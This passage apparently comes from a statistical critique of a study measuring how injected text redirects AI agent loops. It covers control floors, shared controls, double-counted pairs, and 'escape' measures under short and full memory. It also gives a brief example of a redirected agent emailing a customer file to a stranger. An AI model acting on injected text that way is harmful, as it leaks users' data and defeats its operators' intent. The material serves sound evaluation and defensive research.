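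In the loop that keeps its history, the same change lowered the rate much less, from 54% to 40% at 80 tokens and from 70% to 36% at 200. An agent whose harness replaces its history with a summary could show the larger gap if hostile text gets into the summary. Whether 12 to 32% is an effect depends on how often two control runs of the replacing loops disagree, which can't be inferred from the 34.7% in the other loop.

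Like any background rate, the floor applies only to the setup that produced it, which here includes how end states are grouped. Using fewer groups usually lowers the floor but also makes collisions more common, so it doesn't necessarily make the effect easier to see.

Sharing random draws between the two runs lowers the floor without changing the groups. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) goes further by working out which random draws could have produced the recorded run and reusing them with a different prompt. In a case study of 5G network control, this predicted the alternative outcome better than simply rerunning the system with the new prompt. With either method, control B has to share with A whatever the treated run shares with A, or the floor will be too high.

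### What a shared control does to the error

The evaluator compares control A with B to get the floor and with Z to get the raw rate. If A's outcome is unusual, it will probably disagree with both B's and Z's. That raises both the floor and the raw rate, so part of the error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other.

In the folder example where the text makes half the runs delete everything, the corrected rate has a standard error of 7.4 percentage points with 100 units and a shared control. Using a separate pair of controls for the floor would give 7.8 points and take four runs per unit instead of three. Sharing doesn't reduce the standard error when the text pushes runs into a state that controls seldom reach, because an unusual A will then match the treated run and disagree with B, so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

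The paper's algorithm compares Z only with A, which wastes information because B is an equally good control. Averaging the comparisons of Z with A and Z with B lowers the standard error in the folder example from 7.4 to 6.7 points without extra runs.

The same 200 controls also served all eight doses in Kaplanski's main experiment. Sharing controls is efficient and makes differences between doses more reliable, since an unusual set of controls tends to shift the results for every dose in the same direction. But that shift could make the whole curve too high or too low, so eight positive net differences are not eight independent confirmations that the text has an effect.

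Reusing controls also makes it easy to overstate the sample size. Four controls for one starting text form six pairs, so 50 starting texts give 300 pairs. The paper counts 600, apparently because it counts A against B and B against A separately. Double counting doesn't change the floor, but it makes the floor's 95% interval too narrow, at 31.0 to 38.6%. With 300 independent pairs, the interval would be about 29 to 40%. The corrected rate for 400 tokens would be 53% with a floor of 29%, and 45% with a floor of 40%.

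Even the wider interval is calculated as if the six pairs were independent, but they aren't, because they were made from only four runs. The starting texts also came from only five families, such as philosophical or practical prompts, which behaved very differently. In the pilot, 200 tokens produced disagreement in 9 of 10 philosophical runs but only 3 of 10 creative ones. When Kaplanski resampled whole families, the interval for the half-effect dose ran from 8.5 to 242 tokens. Resampling should keep all of a starting text's control and treated runs together, as with the clustered tasks discussed earlier, and should draw whole families if the result is meant to apply to new families.

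### Whether the change lasts

A run that ends in a different cluster from its control may have moved there long after the inserted text stopped affecting it. Kaplanski therefore adds two stricter measures that follow a single run. Both require the run to change cluster at the injection, between steps 14 and 15. An escape also requires the run to end outside the cluster it started from. The strictest measure requires it to end in the cluster it moved to at the injection.

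The paper compares a short memory, which keeps only the last 12,000 characters, with a full memory that keeps everything. The results in the table above used the short memory.

| Memory and dose | Changed cluster at injection | Escaped | Stayed in the new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 400 tokens | 35% | 28% | 16% |
| Full, 400 tokens | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| Full, 1,500 tokens | 94% | 79% | 51% |
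| Full, 2,000 tokens | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| Full, 3,000 tokens | 96% | 78% | 41% |

The 28% escape rate comes from the paper's counts. Of 200 runs, 69 changed cluster at the injection. Of those, 32 stayed in the new cluster, 24 ended in a third one and 13 went back, so 56 of the 200 escaped. Elsewhere Kaplanski gives the escape rate as about 36%, which can't be right for these runs because only 34.5% changed cluster at the injection.

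With the short memory, neither measure reached 50% at any tested dose. Judging only the model's latest output, instead of the last 4,000 characters, raised the strictest measure at 400 tokens from 16% to 27%, and another clustering method raised it to 39.5%. With the full memory, escapes passed 50% at about 400 tokens, and the strictest measure first passed it at about 1,500. Kaplanski attributes the difference to the short memory dropping the inserted text within 10 to 15 steps, after which the loop drifts back.

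The figures at 400 tokens don't support that explanation well, though it is plausible. The two versions already differ at the injection, when 35% of runs changed cluster with the short memory and 68% with the full one. Memory can't have caused this difference, because the text was still under 12,000 characters at step 15 and the short memory hadn't dropped anything yet. Among the runs that changed cluster, 81% escaped with the short memory and 78% with the full one. The gap between the two versions is more likely due to different cluster boundaries in the two experiments. To test the effect of memory, an evaluator should sort both sets of runs into the same clusters.

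Large doses make the first step of both measures almost automatic. An inserted passage of 1,000 tokens is about 4,000 characters long, which fills all the text used for clustering. The run is therefore recorded as changing cluster whatever the model does next. Waiting a few steps before recording the new cluster avoids most of this problem.

The length of the runs also affects the measured rate. The strictest measure falls from 51% at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000, which seems odd for a larger dose. When Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps, the rate at 2,000 tokens rose to 46%, while the rate at 1,500 stayed at about 53%. The remaining dip, measured against the average of the doses on either side, was small enough to be chance. Recording the new cluster three steps later also halved the original dip. The dip therefore seems to come mostly from the timing of the measurement.

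Neither measure has a reported control rate. Untreated runs can also change cluster between steps 14 and 15 and end up somewhere else, though probably not often, since one step replaces only a small part of the text. At 20 tokens, 3.5% of treated runs met the strictest definition. If the true background rate were that high, the corrected rate at 400 tokens with the short memory would be (16 − 3.5)/96.5, or 13%. The evaluator can measure the actual background rate without new runs by scoring the existing controls at the same three steps. The 34.7% floor does not apply to these measures, because they compare a run with its own past.

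Like any outcome that lets a run recover, both measures can also miss harm done before the recovery. An agent that emails a customer file to a stranger at step 16 and then returns to its work would not count as redirected.
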